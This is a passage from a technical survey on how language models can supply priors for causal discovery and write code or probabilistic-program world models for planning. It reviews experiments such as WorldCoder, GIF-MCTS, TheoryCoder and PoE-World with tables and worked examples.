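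Finally, the language model's answers can replace the statistical tests inside the PC algorithm. In *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery*, Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether one variable is independent of another given a third, collected ten answers to each question and took a vote. For Asia, a standard test network of eight variables related to lung disease, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time, against 58% for a method that used data. On a protein network it was right 93% of the time, but Cohrs and colleagues could not compute the other scores, probably because GPT-4 gave the same answer to almost every question. When they swapped the two variables in a question, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer only 51% of the time, and GPT-4 87%. Even perfect answers would identify only the equivalence class, so this method doesn't use any information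 the language model might provide about the direction of causation.

### A soft prior on three variables

Darvariu and colleagues give a language model three options for each pair of variables: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other. They take the probability the model assigns to each answer letter, much as Kim and colleagues did for the toaster. Then they ask again with the variables swapped and average the results, because the two orders often give different answers.

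For the alarm and the lift, suppose the probability that the alarm is the cause is 0.94 in one order and 0.86 in the other, for an average of 0.90. The reverse direction and "no relationship" each get 0.05. For the lift and the crowd, suppose the corresponding probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Suppose also that the data show direct links between alarm and lift and between lift and crowd, but not between alarm and crowd, which leaves four possible graphs. The data are equally probable under three of them and, in this example, a twentieth as probable under the collider, in which the alarm and the crowd both affect the lift.

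| Graph | Prior weight | Relative probability of the data | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm → lift → crowd | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.720 | 1 | 93.6% |
| alarm ← lift → crowd | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 | 1 | 5.2% |
| alarm ← lift ← crowd | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 1 | 0.6% |
| alarm → lift ← crowd | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090 | 0.05 | 0.6% |

With equal priors, the first three graphs would have about 33% each.

The prior can do just as much harm. If the language model had reversed the direction between the alarm and the lift, with 0.90 for the lift as the cause, the true graph would end up with a probability of less than 5%, and more hours of the same log wouldn't change that. A wrong prior on a coefficient loses its influence as data accumulate, but correcting a wrong direction within an equivalence class takes a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment. If someone switched the lift off five times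 and no alarm rang, that result would be about 19 times as probable under the true direction as under the wrong one (0.9⁵ against 0.5⁵), which would roughly cancel the prior odds of 18 to 1 against it.

### What the prior added in experiments

Darvariu and colleagues tested three small open models on the Asia network and two larger networks, Child (20 variables, medical) and Insurance (27 variables), with 1,000 samples from each. Allowing the answer "no causal relationship", instead of forcing a choice between two directions, improved every measure of answer quality in every setting.

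They combined the answers with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information is computed from the data and measures how strongly two variables are related, but not which one affects the other, so the direction has to come from the language model. For the alarm and the lift, the mutual information is about 0.21 bits whichever way the arrow points. Multiplying it by the language model's values for the two possible arrows, 0.90 and 0.05, gives scores of 0.19 and 0.01.

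In the first experiment, they added the highest-scoring arrows one by one, without creating loops, until the graph had as many arrows as the true one. The table gives the average number of arrows you would then have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. The last column is for a graph without arrows and follows from this definition, since such a graph needs one addition for each true arrow.

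| Network | Random scores | Llama 3 8B alone | Mutual information alone | Both | No arrows at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12.6 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Child | 45.3 | 43.1 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 25 |
| Insurance | 92.1 | 79.6 | 68.5 | 56.0 | 52 |

On Asia and Insurance, the language model alone did worse than mutual information, but combining the two helped. On Child, which needs specialist knowledge, only the combination with Mistral 7B beat mutual information, at 23.5. Despite these gains, the graphs were poor. The best one for Insurance needed more corrections than an empty graph.

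Darvariu and colleagues also used the scores to guide a full search, which chose the final graph using a formula that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. On Insurance, with the smallest search budget, Llama 3 and mutual information together reduced the corrections by 26% compared with an unguided search, while mutual information alone reduced them by 23%. With a hundred times the budget, the reductions were 4% and 2%. The language model made more difference on Asia, where the best combination reduced the corrections by 49% at the largest budget, compared with 37% for mutual information alone. However, Asia is small and has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

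### Errors that recur

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalBN-Bench*, tested 19 language models on 15 standard networks, the largest with 109 variables. On networks with more than 50 variables, the language models often scored less than half as well as conventional algorithms. The newest model tested was GPT-4-Turbo, so the scores are out of date.

Their graphs were too dense, with most of the correct arrows but also many wrong ones. Asking about one pair at a time probably contributes to this, because linking "alarm" and "crowd" makes sense when the question doesn't mention the lift. Zou and Liu found a similar confusion in regression priors, where language models returned overall associations instead of direct effects. Darvariu and colleagues got better answers from the Llama models by listing all the variables first. The wording of the question also matters. The GPT models' graphs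 needed 179 corrections on average when Zhou and colleagues asked whether one variable "causes" another, and 611 when they used "influence" instead of "cause".

Colliders were the hardest structure for the GPT models. Zhou and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. The GPT models averaged 0.49 on chains, 0.44 on common causes and 0.37 on colliders. The open models scored about 0.16 on both common causes and colliders. The weakness on colliders matters less when data are available, since they are the only one of the three structures whose direction data can reveal.

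The language models' performance also depended heavily on variable names. In the Asia network, the variable "Asia" stands for a visit to Asia, and most models did better when its name made that clear. In two networks with obscure variable names such as "s2251", changing the names made almost no difference. Adding 500 rows of data to the prompt helped the GPT models on small and medium networks but not on large ones, and the open models could not process the numbers at all.

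### Should a language model have any say?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that such failures follow from how language models work. A language model calculates the probability of a text by predicting each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes only. Suppose rain wets the ground and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know whether the ground is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict how people walk, yet the word "rain" still affects how a language model continues the sentence. They conclude that language models should not determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points, whether through fixed constraints or soft priors. They would let a language model propose starting graphs, suggest changes and help to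 remove loops, but would use a score calculated from the data to choose the final graph.

The point about word order shows that a language model is not itself a causal graph, but its answers can still contain information about causes, because people often state causes in writing. Wu and colleagues rely on this information themselves when they use a language model to guide the search.

They also object to adding a prior's score to a data score, on the grounds that the two are on different scales. This is right if the prior's score is an arbitrary bonus. But Bayes' rule in logarithmic form is itself a sum:

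log P(graph | data) = log P(data | graph) + log P(graph) + constant

Adding the two terms is sound when the first is the log probability of the data, or a good approximation to it, and the second comes from a proper probability distribution over graphs. Under Bayes' rule, a large dataset can rightly outweigh the prior, though Wu and colleagues worry about this. They add that fast algorithms that score one variable at a time can't use priors that concern the whole graph. These algorithms can still use priors on individual arrows.

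Their experiment is harder to answer. They used GPT-4's judgements as soft priors on 14 small networks, once with carefully edited background text and once with ordinary text from sites such as Wikipedia. With the ordinary text, most of GPT-4's wrong arrows remained after scoring. The edited text reduced the errors, but only because people had put accurate causal statements into it. Soft priors evidently filter out errors less reliably than their name suggests. In the lift example, this was because the data gave no grounds to reject a reversed arrow.

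The same fact undermines the alternative that Wu and colleagues propose. Common scoring formulas give every graph in an equivalence class the same score. If a language model steers the search to one of these graphs first, moving to another doesn't improve the score, so the language model has in effect chosen the direction of the arrows. Their procedure also first removes pairs of variables that the language model rates as very unlikely to be related. Unless a later step can restore these pairs, this rules out any arrow between them.

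A prior with some wrong arrows can still help if its correct arrows outweigh them. *PRCD-MAP* measured how often a true arrow scored higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Priors from a language model raised this frequency by 0.067 on air-quality data and by 0.089 on medical data, and all five versions of the prior helped on both. The number of wrong arrows a prior can contain before it stops helping depends on the type of error.

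### Catching reversed arrows

*Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2023) compared three types of wrong arrow by forcing them into searches on random graphs with 20 variables and 20 arrows. With no forced arrows, the learned graph needed 10.0 corrections on average. Forcing in six arrows from indirect causes raised this to 12.9, six between unrelated variables to 18.7, and six reversed arrows to 27.9, or about three extra corrections per reversed arrow. Arrows from indirect causes, which make language models' graphs too dense, were thus the least harmful of the three.

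A reversed arrow does more damage because the algorithm adds further arrows to compensate. Suppose that alarms and power cuts both stop the lift, and the stopped lift causes a crowd. A wrong prior forces the arrow to run from the crowd to the lift. In the resulting graph, crowds are independent of alarms and power cuts, but in the data they tend to form when either occurs. To fit the data, the algorithm adds arrows from the alarm and the power cut to the crowd. The forced arrow then belongs to two triangles that the true graph doesn't contain.

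Chen and colleagues call such a structure a "quasi-circle" and use it as a warning sign. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn a graph with all the prior arrows forced in.
2. Mark every prior arrow that belongs to a triangle as suspect.
3. Reverse the suspect arrows and learn the graph again.
4. If the reversed version of an arrow also becomes suspect, drop the arrow altogether.
5. Repeat until no new suspects appear or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

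The test used four standard networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 samples each. The table shows the average number of corrections needed when the prior contained four correct arrows and four wrong ones.

| Network | No prior | Prior forced in | Prior forced in, then checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 3.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Child | 12.0 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Alarm | 23.0 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| Insurance | 39.0 | 32.9 | 28.0 |

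With the check, a prior that was half wrong gave better results than no prior on three of the four networks. On Alarm, a 37-variable network, offsetting four wrong arrows took about ten correct ones without the check and fewer than six with it. Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of about 60%, but their detailed results range from 37% to 70% and average 54%. The method kept about 90% of the correct arrows. When every prior arrow was correct, the check sometimes made the graph slightly worse, because true graphs can contain triangles too.

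The method can miss errors in simple chains. If the prior reverses one arrow in alarm → lift → crowd, the algorithm can reverse the other as well and fit the data perfectly, so no triangle appears. The theory also assumes plentiful data, but people most need a prior when data are scarce. Although the title mentions language models, Chen and colleagues generated the wrong arrows at random from the true graphs. A language model's errors are likely to have common causes, as Zou and Liu found for regression priors, so the check may not catch them at the same rate.

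### Graphs newer than the training text

Many of these experiments use old public networks, which the language model may have memorized. In a test by Srivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow in the Asia network when given the network's name and variables but none of its arrows. *DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that memory explained its own language model's results on benchmark graphs, so the problem may vary with the model and the dataset. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* avoids the problem by using random graphs built from a database of causal relations instead of published graphs.

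Srivastava and colleagues instead took four graphs from scientific papers published after the training cutoff of the language model they tested. Experts had drawn three of them, on Alzheimer's disease and COVID-19. For the fourth, on bus delays in Sweden, experts had listed only which arrows must exist and which can't. The table gives F1 scores. "Combined" means the PC algorithm run with the language model's arrows as fixed constraints.

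| Graph | Variables | Best method without a language model | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The same language-model method had scored 0.93 on the Asia graph, so the new graphs were much harder. The combination still did better than both of the other methods on all four new graphs, though every method failed on the largest. When the original data were unavailable, Srivastava and colleagues generated data from the experts' graph, and such data are easier to learn from than real measurements.

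The language model's accuracy depended heavily on how it was questioned. On the lung graph, asking about every pair of variables gave arrows that were right only 26% of the time. Working outwards from one variable to the next raised this to 90%, but found less than half of the true arrows. The arrows that the language model did not propose were a poor guide to what the graph should leave out. When Srivastava and colleagues forbade some of them, the combined scores fell. By contrast, forbidding the arrows that experts had ruled out for the Swedish buses raised the score from 0.67 to 0.70.

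They repeated the tests with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1, and the combination again did better than either part. But both models were released after the four graphs were published, so the graphs may have been in their training data. Srivastava and colleagues recommend building new test graphs from each year's papers. A fair test of 2026 language models would need graphs published after those models' training cutoffs.

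## How does a language model write a world model as a program?

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but a robot choosing its next move also needs to predict exactly what each action will do. A code world model is a program that makes these predictions, and a planner can call it repeatedly to compare possible courses of action. This approach is easiest in puzzles and games where the whole state is visible.

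Asking the language model for every prediction would be far too slow. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, timed GPT-4 Turbo as it predicted single steps of CartPole, a task where a cart balances a pole. Each prediction took 2.2 seconds, while a Python program took 0.00005 seconds. A planner examining 1,000 possible moves would need about 37 minutes with the language model and 0.05 seconds with the program. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were also all wrong, both in CartPole and in the two other tasks the researchers timed.

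### Draft, test and revise

Most of the methods share one loop:

1. The builder describes the domain to the language model, including its objects, the available actions and sometimes the full rules.
2. The language model drafts a program.
3. The system runs the draft on recorded transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
4. Where a prediction differs from the record, the system sends the code and the failure back to the language model.
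5. The language model revises the code, and the system tests it again, until every transition matches or the budget of calls runs out.
6. A planner uses the best program to choose actions.

Take an invented world in which a robot moves right along a corridor. Keys lie on squares 1 and 2, locked doors block squares 4 and 6, and the exit is on square 7. From this description and a short record of the robot's first attempts, a language model might draft:

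```python
def step(state, action):
    s = dict(state)
    ahead = s["x"] + 1
    if action == "right" and ahead not in s["locked"]:
        s["x"] = ahead
    elif action == "pick_up" and s["x"] in s["keys"]:
        s["keys"] = s["keys"] - {s["x"]}
        s["held"] += 1
    elif action == "open" and ahead in s["locked"] and s["held"] > 0:
        s["locked"] = s["locked"] - {ahead}
    return s
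```

Here `ahead` is the next square to the right, and `held` is the number of keys the robot is carrying.

The draft follows the way keys usually work, since an ordinary key doesn't wear out after one use. In this world, however, each key breaks in the lock. Suppose the record has 20 transitions, including one in which the robot stands on square 3 with one key and opens the first door. The draft predicts that the robot still has a key afterwards, but the record shows that it has none. The other 19 transitions match, because each test starts from the recorded state and a mistake can't spread to later steps. The system reports the failure, and the language model adds a line to the end of the `open` rule:

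```python
        s["held"] -= 1
```

The first draft was 95% accurate, but it would have stopped the robot from reaching the exit. With it, the planner's shortest route takes 10 actions and collects only one key, which leaves the robot stuck at the second door with no way back. With the repaired program, the planner finds an 11-action route that collects both keys. If the record had contained only walking and picking up keys, and the robot had never opened a door, the first draft would have passed every test.

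### Planning languages

Before researchers used Python for this, they often had language models write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL file lists each action with its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects. The corrected rule for doors would look like this:

```
(:action open
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (facing ?d) (locked ?d) (holding ?k))
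  :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (not (holding ?k))))
```

PDDL is easy to read, and fast planners for it already exist. In 2023, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues used a language model to write complete PDDL domains, with people correcting the drafts, as Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) recount in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*. Automatic validators can catch some mistakes, such as a malformed rule, but a validator that checks only the file's form can't detect a missing effect, like a key breaking. Most of Djaffal and colleagues' drafts, for example, passed a mechanical audit but didn't match the reference.

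Dainese and colleagues point out that PDDL-based methods also depend on having the right predicates, such as `locked` and `holding`, and need a separate controller to turn an action like "open the door" into movements. Python doesn't have these restrictions, but it allows many more programs, so there are more ways to get a rule wrong.

### Learning while acting

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the agent collects its own record instead of starting with an existing one, as in the corridor example. After the agent has taken at least ten actions, GPT-4 drafts two Python functions, one for the next state and one for the reward. A planner then chooses most of the moves, with one in twenty made at random, and GPT-4 revises the program when an observation contradicts it.

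The program has to meet two conditions. It must reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, so that for every recorded state s, action a and next state s′,

T(s, a) = s′

where T is the program's transition function, and likewise for the rewards. It must also predict that some sequence of actions leads from the start to a reward. Tang and colleagues call this condition optimism. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never earned a reward or even found the key. Optimism favours a program in which touching the key earns a reward. The agent goes to the key, receives nothing, and GPT-4 has to change the program, but the agent has made progress towards the door.

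Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how long this can take. The agent needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach the goal. D is the largest number of steps between any two states by the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one could rule out a program that fits all the others. If D is 20 and K is 9, the limit is 200 actions. The proof assumes a perfect planner and a language model that always finds a program meeting both conditions, and neither is guaranteed in practice.

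The WorldCoder agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and its only instruction was to win. It built its program during the first 50 actions. The program also worked on levels with more boxes, although the planner couldn't solve levels with five or more. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, a method in which the language model reasons in text and then picks each action itself, is the more relevant comparison. It solved only 15% of basic levels, give or take 8 points. Writing WorldCoder's program used about 400,000 tokens (fragments of text) and cost about $15, after which the agent could act without calling GPT-4 again.

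In ALFWorld, the text-based household that Li and colleagues also used, WorldCoder wrote a program of more than 250 lines and usually completed a task in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps. Without the optimism condition, it earned no reward on any task.

### Choosing which draft to revise

A repair can fix one rule and break two others, so always revising the newest draft may lead to a dead end. WorldCoder keeps its earlier drafts and uses a random draw to decide which one to revise. In the version that Dainese and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, a draft that reproduces a share r of the transitions starts with the distribution

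Beta(1 + 5r, 1 + 5(1 − r))

which is a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. The system draws a number from each draft's curve and revises the draft with the highest number. The corridor draft, with r = 0.95, has an average draw of 0.82. A draft that reproduces 12 of the 20 transitions has an average of 0.57, so it sometimes wins. The method also favours drafts that it has revised less often.

Dainese and colleagues proposed a different search, GIF-MCTS ("Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search"). Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of options, spending more time on branches that have scored well while still trying less explored ones. Here, the language model can continue a partial program, improve a working program using one of its wrong predictions, or fix a program that crashes. A crashed program would normally score zero and drop out of the search, so the system gives it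 a temporary high score and allows up to three attempts to fix it.

They tested both methods on 18 standard control tasks. Each task came with a written description and, in most cases, ten recorded attempts of at most 100 steps, half of them random. A program earned a third of a point each for correctly predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode had ended. They also measured how well a planner did with the program, on a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 matches the same planner with access to the real environment.

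| Language model and tasks | Accuracy, GIF-MCTS | Accuracy, WorldCoder | Planning score, GIF-MCTS | Planning score, WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 6 tasks with discrete actions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 70B, 12 tasks with continuous actions | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 6 tasks with discrete actions | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 12 tasks with continuous actions | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

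GIF-MCTS did better throughout, but often by less than the margin of error, and the GPT-4 Turbo results come from a single run. The difference between the two kinds of task is much larger. Most of the continuous tasks involve simulated bodies with joints, and the programs had no physics simulator to call. On five of the twelve, GPT-4 Turbo's best programs scored 0.33 or 0.34, which a program could achieve by always predicting that the episode isn't over. An inexact program can still be useful. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target, the program was only 42% accurate but gave a planning score of 0.88.

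These results are from 2024, and language models have since become much better at programming. Later methods changed both the language model and the structure of the program it writes.

### Dividing the program into parts

A long program is hard to repair because a mistake could be anywhere in it. Ahmed and colleagues' system, TheoryCoder, divides the world model into two levels. The researchers wrote the upper level by hand for each game, as a PDDL file of general actions such as "move to" or "push a box into a hole". The lower level is a Python program that predicts what each key press does, which GPT-4o writes after up to ten random actions. A PDDL planner finds a series of subgoals, and a simple search using the Python program finds the key presses that reach each one.

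The subgoals help with repairs because they label the record. In the puzzle game Baba is You, the player pushes words around to change the rules. When the agent formed the sentence "rock is flag", every rock turned into a flag, which GPT-4o's program had not predicted. The failure report included the subgoal's name, "form rule: rock is flag", and GPT-4o added the missing rule. In another level, GPT-4o needed four attempts to write the rule that pushing a rock into goop removes both. The first attempt removed only the rock, the second removed the goop in the wrong circumstances, the third made an irrelevant change to the flag, and the fourth was correct.

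The baseline was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, which chose the moves directly. Both systems received a description of the game, and each could call its language model up to six times per level.

| Game | Levels | Solved by o1 | Calls, o1 | Solved by TheoryCoder | Calls, TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 49 | 17 | 2 |
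| Baba is You | 13 | 8 | 39 | 13 | 7 |

The call counts are not quite comparable, because o1 needed at least one call for every level, while TheoryCoder could reuse its program. The handwritten PDDL also gave TheoryCoder knowledge that o1 lacked. To check whether this mattered in Baba is You, Ahmed and colleagues put the correct rules and a winning high-level plan in o1's prompt, and it still failed four of the 13 levels. Knowing the rules evidently wasn't enough for o1 to plan reliably. The PDDL's clearest benefit was speed. On one Sokoban level, planning took 0.4 seconds with its subgoals and 150 seconds without them.

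PoE-World divides the program much further. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, each for a single regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The system turns each program's prediction into probabilities by adding some noise, then multiplies them:

p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

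Here p₁ is the probability that the first program gives to the next state, and θ₁ is that program's weight. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one.

Suppose the robot in the corridor tries to move right from square 3. One program gives a probability of 0.8 to reaching square 4 and 0.2 to staying put. Another program, for locked doors, gives 0.1 to moving and 0.9 to staying. If the weights, used as exponents, are 1 and 2, the scores are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for moving and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for staying, so the combined model gives staying a probability of about 95%. A program that doesn't apply to the current situation treats all outcomes as equally likely, so it has no effect on the result.

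The system chooses the weights that make the recorded frames most probable and removes programs with very low weights. This can eliminate a bad rule without rewriting the others. Because the model outputs probabilities, it can also represent some randomness, unlike WorldCoder's program.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, using a demonstration of less than a minute for each. They also made a variant of each game with more objects or a new layout and gave no demonstration for it. The table includes PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network without a world model. Pong scores are the difference in points at the end of a game played to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, any positive score means the player collected the first key.

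| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves (ReAct) | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

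PoE-World learned far more from little data than the other methods did, but it still lost at Pong by a wide margin, and PPO overtook it there after more than a million steps. On Montezuma's Revenge, which is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning, PPO never scored. However, PoE-World needs a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The researchers had to adapt the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

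### Programs from a rulebook

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to two-player games. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules of a game and a record of five matches, and wrote functions for the legal moves, the effect of a move, the end of the game and the score. The system turned every recorded transition into tests and sent failures back to the model until the program passed them all or the budget ran out.

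In five of the ten games, both players can see the whole state. Three of these are noughts and crosses, Connect Four and backgammon. The researchers invented the other two, generalised versions of noughts and crosses and of chess, so that no code for them existed online. The language model wrote a correct program for each of the five. The researchers checked the programs on 10,000 new transitions to make sure they didn't merely fit the five recorded games.

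A planner then used each program to play, running 1,000 simulated continuations before every move. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in all five games. Against the same planner using the game's real code, neither side had a clear advantage, so relying on the written programs weakened play little or not at all. Much of the advantage over Gemini came from the search, so the result doesn't show that Gemini understood the games better when it wrote code. For generalised noughts and crosses, Gemini also wrote a function that estimates how good a position is. There were no recorded answers to check these estimates against, so the system generated several functions and chose the one that did best in a tournament. Games with hidden cards were harder to model, especially gin rummy.

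*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the result on noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but also argues that a program can predict transitions accurately and still lead to poor play. Other researchers have moved beyond games. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which represents websites as a fixed set of pages with exact rules for moving between them. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules of a visual world as code, and a separate video model turns the resulting states into images.

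### What comes from the language model and what from the data

The rules in a successful program could come from the language model's training text, the description in the prompt or the recorded transitions. Most of the experiments combine all three, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

A language model learns about familiar objects and the likely effects of actions from its training text. Tang and colleagues think GPT-4's knowledge of Sokoban was almost certainly an important reason why WorldCoder learned the game so quickly. Dainese and colleagues noticed that some numbers in the CartPole programs resembled those in published code, although the main logic was different. The model also learns common ways of writing programs from its training text. Piriyakulkij and colleagues got better results when they asked for ordinary Python instead of programs with explicit probabilities,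 presumably because ordinary Python is much more common online.

The language model uses the recorded transitions mainly to correct details in the program. In ALFWorld, WorldCoder's later revisions added rules that the agent can't pick up an object while holding another, or take an object out of a closed container. General knowledge of kitchens wouldn't settle either point. For example, a person can carry two cups, so the first rule is specific to the simulator.

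Tang and colleagues tested whether WorldCoder depended on remembering Sokoban by adding a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks one of them. WorldCoder learned this rule too, and used the teleporters to finish levels faster. Ordinary Sokoban doesn't have this rule, so it must have come from the data. But the rest of the game was unchanged, so the test shows that WorldCoder could extend a familiar game, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar one.

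Dainese and colleagues separated the role of the description from that of the data more cleanly. They used a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a game whose manual explains which item defeats which monster. With up to 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS produced a perfect program from a mixture of successful and failed attempts. They then repeated the experiment with only ten failed attempts, so the data contained no rewards for winning. The new program was still perfect on the original data, including the wins. The rule for winning must have come from the manual, which the language model had to understand and turn into code. This worked because the manual was complete and correct. A false statement about winning would have gone unnoticed, since the data contained no wins to check it against.

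Running a program helps partly by exposing coding errors that have nothing to do with the domain. When Dainese and colleagues removed the option to fix crashed programs, the planning score on discrete tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.55. It fell only to 0.79 when they instead removed the option to use a working program's wrong predictions to improve it. These are single runs, but they suggest that Python's error messages helped more than evidence about the world did.

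For comparison, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning method, Conservative Q-Learning, on the same recorded attempts without a language model or a description. GPT-4 Turbo's programs gave better results than this method on three of the six discrete tasks, worse on two and the same on one. They did worse on ten of the twelve continuous tasks. Both approaches could have done better, because Dainese and colleagues used very simple planners with the programs and note that the learned method overfitted the small datasets. Even so, a language model's draft isn't always a better start than the data alone, particularly when the domain's behaviour is hard to express in a few lines of code.

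### Moving a program to a new environment

Someone who already has a program for one building could edit it for the next one instead of starting again. Tang and colleagues tested this in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, balls and boxes. WorldCoder went through five of them in order, starting each time with the program from the one before:

| Environment | Goal | What had changed |
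|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty room | Reach the green square | (first program) |
| 2. Door and key | Open the door with the key and reach the square | New objects and rules |
| 3. Unlock | Open the door | New goal only |
| 4. Fetch | Fetch a green ball | New goal and rules |
| 5. Unlock and pick up | Pick up the red box | New rules |

When the rules changed, the agent had to experiment with the new objects, but it needed fewer episodes than an agent starting from nothing. In the third environment, where only the goal was new, it needed no further experience. GPT-4 rewrote only the reward function, which was possible because the transition function was a separate piece of code.

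The optimism condition was essential here. A version in which GPT-4 wrote a new reward function for each new goal, without checking that the program predicted a way to reach it, struggled to follow the new instructions. When agents had no program to start from, only the one with the optimism condition solved the harder environments. But the researchers had arranged the sequence to show different kinds of transfer, and each environment had a lot in common with the previous ones, so the gains may be smaller between domains that share fewer rules.

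TheoryCoder's program for Baba is You also solved all 40 levels of Baba is AI, a separate version of the game that looks different. The code needed no changes, even when the winning object was a key or a ball instead of a flag. Baba is AI has fewer rules than the version TheoryCoder learned in, so the program already contained everything it needed.

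## What changes when part of the world is hidden or random?

Most of the programs in the previous section return exactly one next state for each action, and the researchers tested them against records of the full state. In an office building, however, the lift sometimes stops for no visible reason, and the robot can't see what is behind a closed door. A model of the building therefore has to include probabilities, and the robot has to infer the state from its sensor readings.

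### Programs that contain chance

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values. Each run produces one possible version of the world, and many runs together give a probability distribution. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed using language models to translate sentences into such programs. General knowledge becomes a `define` statement, an observation becomes a `condition`, and a question becomes a `query`.

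The fire alarm and the lift from the section on causal graphs make a short example, written here in the style of Python:

```python
def world():
    alarm = flip(0.10)
    stopped = flip(0.90) if alarm else flip(0.10)
    return alarm, stopped

condition(stopped)
query(alarm)
```

Here `flip(0.10)` returns "true" 10% of the time. The sentence "the lift has stopped" supplies the condition, and "is there an alarm?" the query. The simplest way to answer is rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the observation. The lift stops in about 180 of 1,000 runs, and the alarm rings in about 90 of those, so the answer is 50%.

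The language model only translates, and a general-purpose algorithm does the inference, so the answer follows from the stated probabilities even if someone adds more observations or asks several related questions. Wong, Grand and colleagues illustrated this with deliberately small examples about tug-of-war matches, family trees, objects on a table, and people's goals and plans.

### A new model for each question

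Someone still has to decide which variables the program should contain. Two years later, Wong, Collins and colleagues, in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, gave this job to the language model as well. Nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a sports match, and a model that included all of it would be too slow to run. Their system, which they call a model synthesis architecture, writes a small new model for each situation:

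1. The language model translates the observations and questions into `condition` and `query` lines. These lines call functions that don't exist yet.
2. It writes eight plain-English accounts of the relevant variables, each with a list of which variables depend on which. It then scores the accounts, and the system keeps the best one.
3. It writes a program that defines the missing functions.
4. If the program runs, the system answers the questions by rejection sampling.

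One story mentioned that a tug-of-war player called Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle. The resulting program gave every athlete a 5% chance of such an injury in any match and cut an injured athlete's pulling strength to 70% of normal. Both numbers are priors elicited from the language model, like those for regression coefficients, but here no data corrected them.

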